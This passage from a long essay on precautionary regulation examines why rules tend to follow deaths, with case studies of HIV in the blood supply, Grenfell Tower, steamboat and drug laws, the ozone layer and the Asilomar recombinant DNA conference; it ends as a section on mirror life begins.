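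Strict rules can also target the wrong products. *Science versus Presumption in Assessing Risk*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares genetically engineered crops with crops bred by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals. According to earlier work by one of its two authors, American field trials of engineered crops cost 10 to 20 times as much as trials of nearly identical conventional ones. Breeders had marketed about 2,250 of the irradiated or chemically treated varieties without prior formal review, although authorities later banned several, including a potato and a celery, because they contained dangerous toxins. In *Lessons for New Technologies*, Marchant wants governments to reject the precautionary principle altogether and to stop discriminating against products because of how they are made.

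One of the defenders' replies is that the Wingspread statement also calls for examining the full range of alternatives, including no action, so it was not meant to consider only one side. That is true, but the statement doesn't explain how to choose when every alternative carries some threat.

The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a better reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), arguing that a precaution has to pass the same test as the activity it restricts. If regulators act on any conceivable harm, they will be unable to do anything. But if they require some minimum of evidence, and apply it equally to the dangers of the precaution, one option will often pass when another fails. In 1925 there was good evidence that lead was a cumulative poison and that cars would spread it through every city. There was much less evidence for Howard's suggestion that civilization depended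 on developing such fuels.

In *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, Beyleveld and Brownsword accept much of the criticism but defend a narrower rule. When regulators know only that a harm is neither impossible nor certain, they may restrict the technology if they judge that the harm would be worse than needlessly giving up its benefits. But even a one-in-a-billion danger is neither impossible nor certain, so this rule can be abused in the same way as invented probabilities.

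Sunstein's objection therefore refutes the strong form as a literal rule, but not Steel's version, because that version makes regulators consider the risks on both sides. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes, and his objection does not support Kehoe's rule, which would let officials ignore any danger that nobody had yet proved.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

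Courts require more evidence to imprison someone than to make them pay damages. Regulators can likewise require more evidence when a measure is expensive, and less when the possible harm is large or permanent. The rule for acting on doubtful warnings, which compares the cost of protection with the average loss it prevents, already works this way.

Suppose a year's use of a chemical might do $1 billion of damage. The damage may end when people stop using the chemical, or the chemical may stay in the soil and do the same damage every year for 50 years. The table shows how likely the danger has to be for each measure to be worthwhile, assuming the measure prevents all the damage and future damage counts as much as present damage.

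| Measure | Damage lasts one year ($1 billion) | Damage lasts 50 years ($50 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Filters costing $10 million | 1% | 0.02% |
| A limit on use costing $500 million | 50% | 1% |
| A ban costing $20 billion | Never worthwhile | 40% |

Someone who thinks the danger is 5 percent likely should support the filters whether or not the damage would last, and the limit only if it would. They should not support the ban in either case.

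Judge Skelly Wright wrote in a 1976 case on leaded gasoline that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public just as a large chance of a lesser harm can. In 2000 the European Commission advised that precautions should be proportionate, account for the costs of both acting and not acting, and be open to revision as evidence improves. It left the question of who must produce that evidence to be decided case by case.

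When nobody can estimate a probability, regulators can still sort risks by the kind of evidence for them. Beyleveld and Brownsword cite a German study of engineered crops that distinguishes risks supported by both theory and data from those supported only by an accepted theory and those supported by neither. A sound theory might justify monitoring or a cheap safeguard, but a ban would normally need data as well.

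A graded scheme does not end the argument, because people who dispute a danger will also dispute its size, but it does change the question. In the 1980s the British government asked a panel of medical researchers whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm. The panel answered in 1988 that it could not conclude that current levels were definitely harmful, but that continuing to reduce them would be prudent. Officials who asked only for proof could have used the first part of that answer to justify doing nothing.

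Graded schemes also depend on someone continuing to collect evidence. The 1926 committee had proposed a similar scheme for leaded gasoline, with regulated sales at first and publicly funded research into whether stricter rules were needed. Ethyl accepted a limit on the lead in each gallon, but without independent research, officials could not tell when to tighten it.

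## Why rules tend to follow deaths

The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed officials to restrict leaded gasoline before anyone had proved that it was harming the public. But being allowed to act early doesn't give officials a reason to do it. Politicians get credit at once for sending checks to flooded families, but if they build a flood wall, they spend the money now and may have left office before the river rises.

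### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters treat spending on disaster relief differently from spending on preparedness. They counted payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, as relief, and earlier work, such as flood control, as preparedness. For nearly every US county, they combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the results, and they allowed for national swings.

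Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. They detected no gain from spending on preparedness, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

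Yet preparedness was a very good investment. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending reduced later damage by about 0.1 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, while preparedness spending came to about $670 million, so each extra dollar saved about $7 within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Given the standard error, the long-run saving could be from about $3 to $27. Even $3 would be a good return, though the next project would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

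Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not relief such as clearing debris. They may simply like receiving money, whatever they think of prevention. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would have rewarded direct payments for preparedness too.

When researchers ask people directly, most say they want prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) note in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that the median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. The federal government gave preparedness about 6 percent, according to Healy and Malhotra's figures. Gilens and colleagues also ran national surveys, in which large majorities wanted more spending on prevention,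 even at the expense of relief or other programs. Many respondents brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it.

Politicians seem to misjudge how much voters care about disaster preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that legislators underestimated support for preparedness. When Anderson and colleagues told voters how much their state was spending, they wanted about six times as much for both preparedness and relief. People can easily ask for more of everything in a survey, so real votes are better evidence. Gilens and colleagues found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

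These results are consistent if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Reporters cover the delivery of relief but seldom a levee that holds. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tried to make prevention more visible through Project Impact, which gave grants to 57 communities and involved local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. If the program caused the difference, politicians could win votes by publicizing prevention.

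### Focusing events

A disaster provides that publicity. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political opportunities develop largely separately. A law becomes likely when the three come together, usually only briefly. A sudden, visible disaster, known as a focusing event, can bring them together by moving a known problem onto the political agenda.

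Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines such events as sudden, fairly rare and harmful, with the harm concentrated in one place or group. Under his definition, officials and the public also learn of them at almost the same time. Companies and agencies therefore lack the control over information that the makers of leaded gasoline had. They cannot, for example, keep a plane crash quiet while they prepare a response.

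California's Central Valley depends on old levees, and in January 2005 experts called the flood danger there a "ticking time bomb". That August, Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans. The next year, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Most voters in Los Angeles supported the bonds, though the city would gain little from the work. Katrina had shown voters what a levee failure could do, even though the Central Valley's levees were no weaker than before.

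The attention did not last, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents listed repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, and some repairs had been finished, but such a large fall probably also reflects fading attention. Funding for pandemic preparedness has followed a similar cycle.

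Living through a disaster does not seem to change people's views. Bechtel and Mannino found that people affected by extreme weather were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness. More patient people were more willing, and so were people who learned that a proposed dam would be cheap or effective. A disaster may therefore influence rules more by changing what legislators discuss than by changing survivors' minds.

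### Procedures that count casualties

Some official procedures require harm before action, even when nobody wants to wait for it. American engineers decide whether an intersection needs traffic lights by consulting a federal manual that lists nine possible justifications. In the 2009 edition, one of them required that other remedies had failed and that at least five crashes that a signal could have prevented had occurred within 12 months. Most of the others depended on factors such as the number of cars or pedestrians, so a busy intersection could qualify without any crashes. But a dangerous intersection with little traffic might not qualify until enough crashes had occurred.

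A city cannot put traffic lights everywhere, and lights can cause rear-end collisions, so it makes sense to look for evidence that an intersection needs them. But crash counts are partly luck. If 100 identical intersections average two crashes a year each, about five of them will have five or more in any one year by chance. If the city installs lights at those five, crashes there will probably fall to about two a year each, even if the lights do nothing. Engineers who compare only the years before and after will conclude that the lights worked, and will have ignored the other 95 intersections, which were just as dangerous.

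For a cost-benefit test, analysts can estimate the chance of an accident from near misses, experiments or engineering models, without relying on past deaths. But an estimate based on past deaths is easier to defend, as the FAA's reliance on fatality records shows. The agency tightened its limits on pilots' working hours in 2011, after a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people. Cargo pilots get just as tired, but their planes carry few people, so a crash usually causes few deaths. The agency exempted them because its analysis found that covering them would cost more than it saved.

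### HIV and the blood supply

In July 1982 the CDC reported that three people with hemophilia had developed the disease soon to be named AIDS. Hemophilia prevents blood from clotting properly, and many patients relied on a clotting concentrate that companies made from the plasma of thousands of donors. Bruce Evatt of the CDC looked for a link between these patients and the gay men, Haitian immigrants and drug users who had the same disease. Evatt recounts in *The tragic history of aids* (2015) that the groups had little in common except a risk of catching diseases carried in blood.

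On January 4, 1983, the CDC brought blood banks, manufacturers, gay organizations, hemophilia groups and other federal agencies together in Atlanta. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The disease detectives puzzle over methods of control* (1983) described the meeting a few days later. The CDC had counted 881 cases of AIDS, eight of them in hemophiliacs. Two more hemophiliacs were under investigation. Eight of these ten patients had died. A baby in San Francisco had also developed AIDS after receiving blood from a donor who had it.

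Nobody had yet identified the virus that causes AIDS, so there was no test for it. CDC scientists suggested asking male blood donors whether they had ever had sex with a man. They also wanted blood banks to test donations for an antibody to hepatitis B, which most AIDS patients had caught at some point.

Both ideas met resistance. Roger Enlow, an immunologist who represented a group of gay doctors, supported testing but opposed a ban on gay donors. The ban reminded him of when blood banks turned away Black donors for fear of syphilis. Aaron Kellner of the New York Blood Center opposed widespread testing, which he said would cost $100 million a year nationally. About 5 percent of healthy donors would also test positive, and blood banks would have to discard their blood. "We must be careful not to overreact," he said. "The evidence is tenuous."

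Donald Francis, a CDC virologist, replied, "When will there be enough cases to act upon?" He asked what the threshold was if there still weren't enough. Later accounts made the question starker, including a chronology by Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry that describes him slamming his fist on the table and asking, in effect, how many cases or deaths the others needed.

Nobody gave him a number, and any number based on visible cases would have been misleading. Cases were doubling every six months, and James Curran of the CDC told the meeting that people fell ill more than a year after infection. If infections were growing at the same rate, 881 cases implied about 3,500 infections with a one-year delay between infection and illness, or about 56,000 with a three-year delay.

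The meeting ended without a decision. David Sencer, who had lost his job at the CDC after the swine flu program, attended as New York City's health commissioner and urged the others not to ignore the problem. The Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995) concludes that the swine flu program damaged the CDC's confidence and made other health agencies more skeptical of its warnings. The cry-wolf effect may therefore be stronger among officials than among people who hear tornado sirens.

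Nine days after the meeting, the main blood banking organizations recommended asking donors about symptoms of AIDS but called questions about sexual preference "inappropriate". A Red Cross memo that month said the CDC "increasingly needs a major epidemic to justify its existence". It also noted that AIDS had probably helped the agency win money for a new laboratory. That may well have been true, but it had no bearing on whether blood was spreading the disease.

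Some makers of clotting concentrate moved faster. Alpha Therapeutic began rejecting high-risk donors, including gay men, in December 1982, and its competitors soon followed. The Institute of Medicine suggests that the competitors feared lawsuits and did not want their products to look less safe than Alpha's. In March 1983, federal health officials asked people in high-risk groups not to give blood, but they did not require blood banks to question donors about sex or to use the hepatitis test. When a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee discussed the test again in December 1983, manufacturers proposed a task force to study it. An internal memo at Cutter Biological, one of the manufacturers, called the task force a "delaying tactic".

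The FDA licensed the first tests for the virus itself in March 1985, after most of the infections from blood had occurred. More than half of the country's 16,000 hemophiliacs contracted HIV from blood products, as did more than 12,000 people who received transfusions. Faster action in January 1983 could not have saved all of them, because many were already infected. Later studies of stored blood suggest that new infections among hemophiliacs peaked in late 1982.

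People who doubted the hepatitis test had reason to. The CDC said it would detect 90 percent of donors with AIDS but never published the evidence, and other researchers estimated 25 to 40 percent. In 1985 the CDC published a good study of donors whose blood had apparently given someone AIDS, and 62 percent of them had the antibody that the test detects.

But the value of the test depended even more on how many donors were infected. In June 1983 the blood banks put the risk at about one AIDS case per million patients. About four million Americans received transfusions each year, so at that rate a perfect test would have prevented four cases a year, at a cost of $25 million each by Kellner's price. If the test had prevented 1,000 infections a year, the cost would have been $100,000 each. The blood banks' estimate was far too low because they counted only people who had already fallen ill.

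Stanford University's blood bank collected better evidence. In July 1983 it began checking donations for an abnormal balance of immune cells, another sign of AIDS. Over two years it discarded 586 of 33,831 donations, and later tests showed that about 11 of the discarded donations contained HIV. That is about one in every 3,000 donations checked, not counting any infected ones that the check missed. AIDS was unusually common around San Francisco, so the national rate was lower, but it was clearly far higher than one in a million. Because blood banks usually divide a donation among three patients, Stanford may have protected 33 people.

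The Institute of Medicine concluded that officials "consistently chose the least aggressive option that was justifiable". It judged that it would have been reasonable in January 1983 to require both donor questioning and hepatitis testing. The institute knew it was judging with hindsight, and a national testing program would have been a gamble on unpublished data. A large trial would have been much easier to defend. Kellner himself had proposed pilot studies in New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco, where most of the patients lived. Blood banks ran a few small studies, but nobody organized one that could settle the dispute.

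The Institute of Medicine also recommended that health agencies decide in advance what level of concern would trigger each response, with small steps for weak evidence and larger ones for stronger evidence. With such a plan, the agencies would already have had an answer to Francis's question. In October 1995 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, appointed a director of blood safety and reduced the industry's influence, as Shaw reported in *Blood Safety Changes Ordered* (1995).

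### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a fire broke out in a kitchen on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 24-story apartment block in London. It spread to the outside wall, climbed to the roof and killed 72 people. During a recent renovation, builders had covered the tower in aluminum panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

Fire had spread up the outside of British apartment blocks before the Grenfell Tower fire. In 1991 it climbed Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool, without killing anyone. In 1999 a fire at Garnock Court, in Scotland, killed one man. A committee of the House of Commons investigated and said the country should take all reasonable precautions without waiting for a fire that killed many people. In 2001 a test for the government showed that panels like those later used at Grenfell burned violently, but the government did not publish the result.

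In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, in south London, killed three women and three children. The coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to the communities secretary, Eric Pickles, in March 2013. She recommended clearer official guidance on fire safety, including how to stop fire from spreading over outside walls, and asked the government to encourage landlords to install sprinklers in tall buildings. Pickles replied that a new edition of the guidance would appear in 2016 or 2017, but it had not appeared by the time of the Grenfell Tower fire.

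People who pressed for stricter guidance attributed the phrase "show me the bodies" to Brian Martin, the civil servant in charge of the guidance. The journalist Peter Apps made it the title of his 2022 book about the fire. That year, Martin told the public inquiry that he had worked under a government that wanted less regulation and expected strong evidence for any new rule. He also said that he had become a single point of failure in his department and had missed several chances to prevent the disaster. Pickles testified that the drive to cut regulation had not applied to building safety, but the inquiry found that documents and other officials contradicted him.

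Anyone waiting for deaths before acting already had seven, from the fires at Garnock Court and Lakanal House. But those buildings had different panels from Grenfell's, and when panels like Grenfell's caught fire on a tower in Melbourne in 2014, nobody died. A skeptic could therefore find a reason to discount each fire. Deaths do not settle an argument if people can still disagree about what caused them or whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

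Residents of Grenfell had also complained about fire safety. In November 2016 a group of them wrote on their blog that only a catastrophe would expose their landlord's incompetence. They were right that the building was dangerous, although they did not identify the panels as the main threat.

The inquiry's final report, in September 2024, blamed decades of failure by governments and the building industry. It found that the department's enthusiasm for cutting regulation had led it to delay or ignore matters of life and death, and that manufacturers had deliberately misled customers about how their products performed in fire tests. An earlier report had concluded that the tower's walls broke the existing building regulations. Better guidance might have stopped the builders from choosing those panels, but the country also needed honest testing and inspectors who would enforce the rules.

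In late 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new tall apartment blocks in England. The ban did not help people in existing buildings, many of whom still lived behind dangerous panels years later.

### Whether deaths bring good rules

American laws on steamboats and medicines show how much the quality of a law can vary, even when each follows a disaster.

| Law | Disaster that preceded it | Main change |
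|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act of 1838 | Explosion of the *Moselle*, 1838 | Boats needed inspections, but the law set few standards |
| Steamboat Act of 1852 | Years of further explosions | Pressure limits, annual boiler tests, and licenses for engineers and pilots |
| Steamboat Act of 1871 | Explosion of the *Sultana*, 1865 | Wider coverage and a central inspection service |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it |
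| Drug Amendments of 1962 | Thalidomide, 1957 to 1961 | Companies also had to show that a drug worked, and the FDA gained control over trials |

The boiler of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed more than 100 people. Within three months, Congress passed a law that required boiler inspections but did not specify how inspectors should test a boiler or how much pressure was safe. The owners paid the inspectors. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had already studied why boilers burst, using federal money, and had published its findings and proposed detailed rules. Congress ignored most of those rules, and boilers kept exploding.

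The 1852 law set technical standards, and deaths from explosions fell. But the standards worked only if people followed them. In April 1865 the *Sultana* left Vicksburg with a hastily patched boiler and more than 2,000 people aboard, though its legal limit was 376. Most were Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. The boilers exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people. Congress took another six years to strengthen the inspection system.

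*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, lists all three steamboat laws among regulations that failed to prevent the harm they targeted. It concludes that regulators of a new technology need technical expertise, central oversight and rules that can adapt. The 1838 law is good evidence for this, since it provided none of them. The note is too hard on the 1852 law, which saved many lives even though it did not save the people on the *Sultana*.

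The drug law of 1938 was much better than the first steamboat law. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell the antibiotic sulfanilamide as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavor but not its safety, and no law required it to test for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

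Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933. After the deaths, it added a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress could have simply banned diethylene glycol in medicines, but that would only have prevented a repeat of the same accident. The broader rule also covered dangers that nobody had thought of, including one that arose in 1960.

That September, the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer. As a graduate student in 1937, she had helped show that diethylene glycol was the poison in the elixir. Under the 1938 law, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was too weak and kept asking for more. In early 1961 she read a report that the drug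 could damage patients' nerves and began to ask what it might do to a fetus.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia made that connection in late 1961, after the drug had injured thousands of babies. The worldwide total was probably more than 10,000. The United States had 17 known cases, some of them from samples that Merrell had been allowed to give to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients. Kelsey was able to prevent most of the harm in America without predicting it because the law required Merrell to show that the drug was safe, and Merrell did not have the evidence.

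The thalidomide story then helped pass a law that was mostly about other problems. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices and useless medicines. His bill was in trouble until newspapers reported in July 1962 how close the country had come to approving thalidomide. The law that passed in October addressed some of the problems the case had exposed by requiring doctors to get patients' consent for drug trials and ending automatic approval after 60 days. But its best-known provision made companies prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so that requirement would not have kept it off the market.

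The number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after 1962. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law and argued that patients had lost more from missing or delayed treatments than they had gained. Others replied that the decline had begun before the law. The law also brought benefits. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 older medicines, it found no good evidence that roughly 1,000 of them worked. The children's injuries don't show whether the law did more good than harm.

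Lessons learned in one country also don't automatically reach others. Americans learned in 1937 that diethylene glycol is poisonous, but in 2022 about 70 children died in the Gambia after taking cough syrups contaminated with it and a similar chemical.

### Having a proposal ready

A disaster can help a neglected proposal because it attracts attention, often has a cause that investigators can trace, and has victims who can be named. In 1937 a mother in Tulsa wrote to President Roosevelt about the death of her six-year-old daughter, who had taken the elixir. No one could name victims of leaded gasoline in this way. Several recent American laws on chatbots likewise followed the suicides of teenagers whose parents spoke publicly.

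Lawmakers sometimes act without deaths, though. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The spill killed no one directly, but television showed dying seabirds and otters for weeks. Congress had argued over an oil spill law for more than a decade, and in August 1990 it passed one that required new tankers to have double hulls. People who fear a danger can therefore try to make it visible in other ways, for example by publicizing near misses or holding public tests. If the British government had shown film of its 2001 test on television, the panels might never have been installed on Grenfell Tower.

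What lawmakers do after a disaster depends heavily on who has a remedy ready. Birkland found that after earthquakes, Congress tended to discuss how to make buildings safer, because an organized group of engineers and scientists had proposals and a federal program to support them. After hurricanes, which also did enormous damage, Congress talked mostly about relief, because no comparable group of experts was pressing for prevention.

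Preparing a proposal takes years, because someone has to gather the evidence, estimate the costs, draft the wording and find out who will object. Public attention may last only months, so legislators who start after a disaster may pass something as weak as the 1838 steamboat law. They may also ignore a draft they already have, as Congress did with the Franklin Institute's advice.

A ready proposal can also fit the disaster poorly, because people who have wanted a law for years will present the latest tragedy as a reason to pass it. Legislators can check the fit by asking whether the proposal would have prevented the deaths and whether it would also cover a similar accident with a different cause. The drug law of 1938 meets both tests.

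## Action taken before the harm was proved

Governments and scientists have sometimes restricted a technology before there was proof that it had hurt anyone. They did this with the gases that threatened the ozone layer, with the first gene-splicing experiments and, since 2024, with mirror life, a kind of organism nobody has made yet. The danger to the ozone layer proved real. The gene-splicing that worried biologists in 1974 turned out to be safe, as far as anyone knows, and it is still unclear how dangerous mirror life would be.

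### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer replacement for refrigerator gases that could poison people or catch fire. By the early 1970s manufacturers were also using them in air conditioners, foam and, above all, spray cans. The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from any factory, and wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

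Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gases ended up. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. Over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms:

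Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. A single atom can do this about 100,000 times. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

The damage would also be slow to reverse. CFC-12, one of the two main types, lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere on average. If everyone had stopped releasing it in 1974, about 60 percent of what was already there would have remained in 2024.

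Nobody had measured any loss of ozone by 1975, when DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health by depleting the ozone layer. Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded gasoline 50 years earlier. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* speculated that Rowland was working for the KGB.

The manufacturers reasonably objected that the forecasts depended on many chemical reactions that nobody had measured well. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory and estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20 percent. It raised its estimate to 16.5 percent in 1979, then lowered it to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. The lower estimates gave some support to the charge that the original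 warning was exaggerated.

The United States had already acted. Many consumers gave up spray cans after 1974, and from late 1978 the government banned CFCs in nearly all of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and the gas was easy to replace. Manufacturers switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which are flammable but cheaper, or sold pumps and roll-on sticks instead.

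American officials considered wider limits on CFCs in 1980 but dropped the idea, and DuPont cut back its search for substitutes. The use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronic parts grew each year. By the mid-1980s world production was approaching its 1974 peak again.

### After the ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low readings, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. No model had predicted the loss, because the models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the extreme cold over Antarctica. These reactions turn harmless chlorine compounds into ones that destroy ozone.

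Scientists were still arguing over the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole when 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Two weeks later, scientists announced results from a research aircraft that had flown into the hole and found ozone falling sharply wherever chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose.

People still disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that it had little effect because nobody could yet explain it. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued that it created a sense of crisis, and that countries would have agreed to a weaker treaty without it. Commercial interests also helped bring about the treaty. American manufacturers preferred it to another domestic ban because it would also bind their foreign competitors,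 and DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes.

A 50 percent cut would still have let chlorine build up in the stratosphere. In 1990 and 1992, governments agreed to end production entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and later in poor ones, which received money to help them switch. Only the ban on spray cans came before anyone had seen damage. The treaty came after the damage was seen but before its cause was proved, and the full phase-out came after that proof.

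American officials estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would cost the United States tens of billions of dollars over several generations and bring trillions in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Many substitutes turned out to be cheaper than expected. Some electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with soapy water, or change the soldering so that the boards didn't need cleaning.

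A NASA team led by Paul Newman (2009) modeled a world that never regulated these gases. In the model, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065, and summer sunlight in cities such as Washington would have burned skin in about five minutes. But the team assumed that production would grow by 3 percent a year, to almost 15 times its 1974 level by 2065, and people would surely have acted before then.

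Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) estimated that without the Montreal Protocol the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. Because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere, a government that waited for such an event before acting would have faced the consequences for decades.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The monkey virus causes tumors in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called Berg to ask what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread from person to person. Berg put off the experiment.

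Two years later, other scientists found a much easier way to splice DNA, so one laboratory's restraint no longer made much difference. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including the two who had invented the easier method, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signers acknowledged that the danger was only potential. As far as anyone knows, all scientists complied.

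The pause on most experiments ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work required only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while the riskiest permitted work required airlocks and sealed cabinets. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and they postponed a few experiments indefinitely.

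The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed rules in 1976. McGarity and Bayer (1983) explain in *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies* that the rules did not bind private companies, but an institution that broke them could lose its federal funding. By 1983 the NIH had used that penalty only once.

Meanwhile, scientists tested the danger. In one experiment, mice ate bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a virus that causes tumors in mice, and none became infected. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had argued for strict controls, changed his mind because of his own research. Other studies found that the usual laboratory bacteria were unlikely to infect people or to pass their DNA to organisms that could. The NIH relaxed the rules in stages and considered dropping nearly all of them, but kept some because the public strongly supported federal controls.

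On one reading of this history, the scientists handled the danger well. While they knew little, they paused two kinds of experiment for several months, which was a small sacrifice. They ran experiments and loosened the rules as the results came in.

The other reading is that the precautions delayed useful work over a danger that never existed. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. The rules caused some waste. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to Porton Down, a military research site in England, to find a secure enough laboratory. A rival group that included the company Genentech succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules did not cover.

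The first reading fits the moratorium better, and the second is a stronger objection to the rules that followed. In 1974 nobody had done the experiments that later reassured people, and even the inventors of the method were worried. By 1978 the evidence was much better, but rules written for the worst case were still in force.

Rules for engineered crops were even harder to loosen. In 1989 the National Research Council concluded that engineered organisms obey the same physical and biological laws as conventionally bred ones. Yet the EPA estimated that a later rule on pest-resistant crops would raise the average cost of applying to test a new plant from $200,000 to $500,000, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's chapter on risk. The chapter adds that large companies gained from such rules because they could buy small competitors that could not afford to comply.

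### Who decided at Asilomar

Another criticism of Asilomar is that the scientists both chose the questions and answered them. The organizers concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Nearly everyone who took part in the decisions was a scientist, and many wanted to do the experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private.

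The agenda at Asilomar covered only accidents. This helped the scientists reach agreement in less than four days, but it left out the real danger of deliberate misuse. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret program that used genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped the program, but the omission weakens the case for remembering the meeting as proof that scientists can manage the dangers of their own field.

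Wider participation might not have slowed the research much either. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, none of them experts in the field, to study the question. After several months the board recommended letting the work continue with slightly stricter precautions than the federal ones.

### Mirror life

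Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life, because thousands of molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

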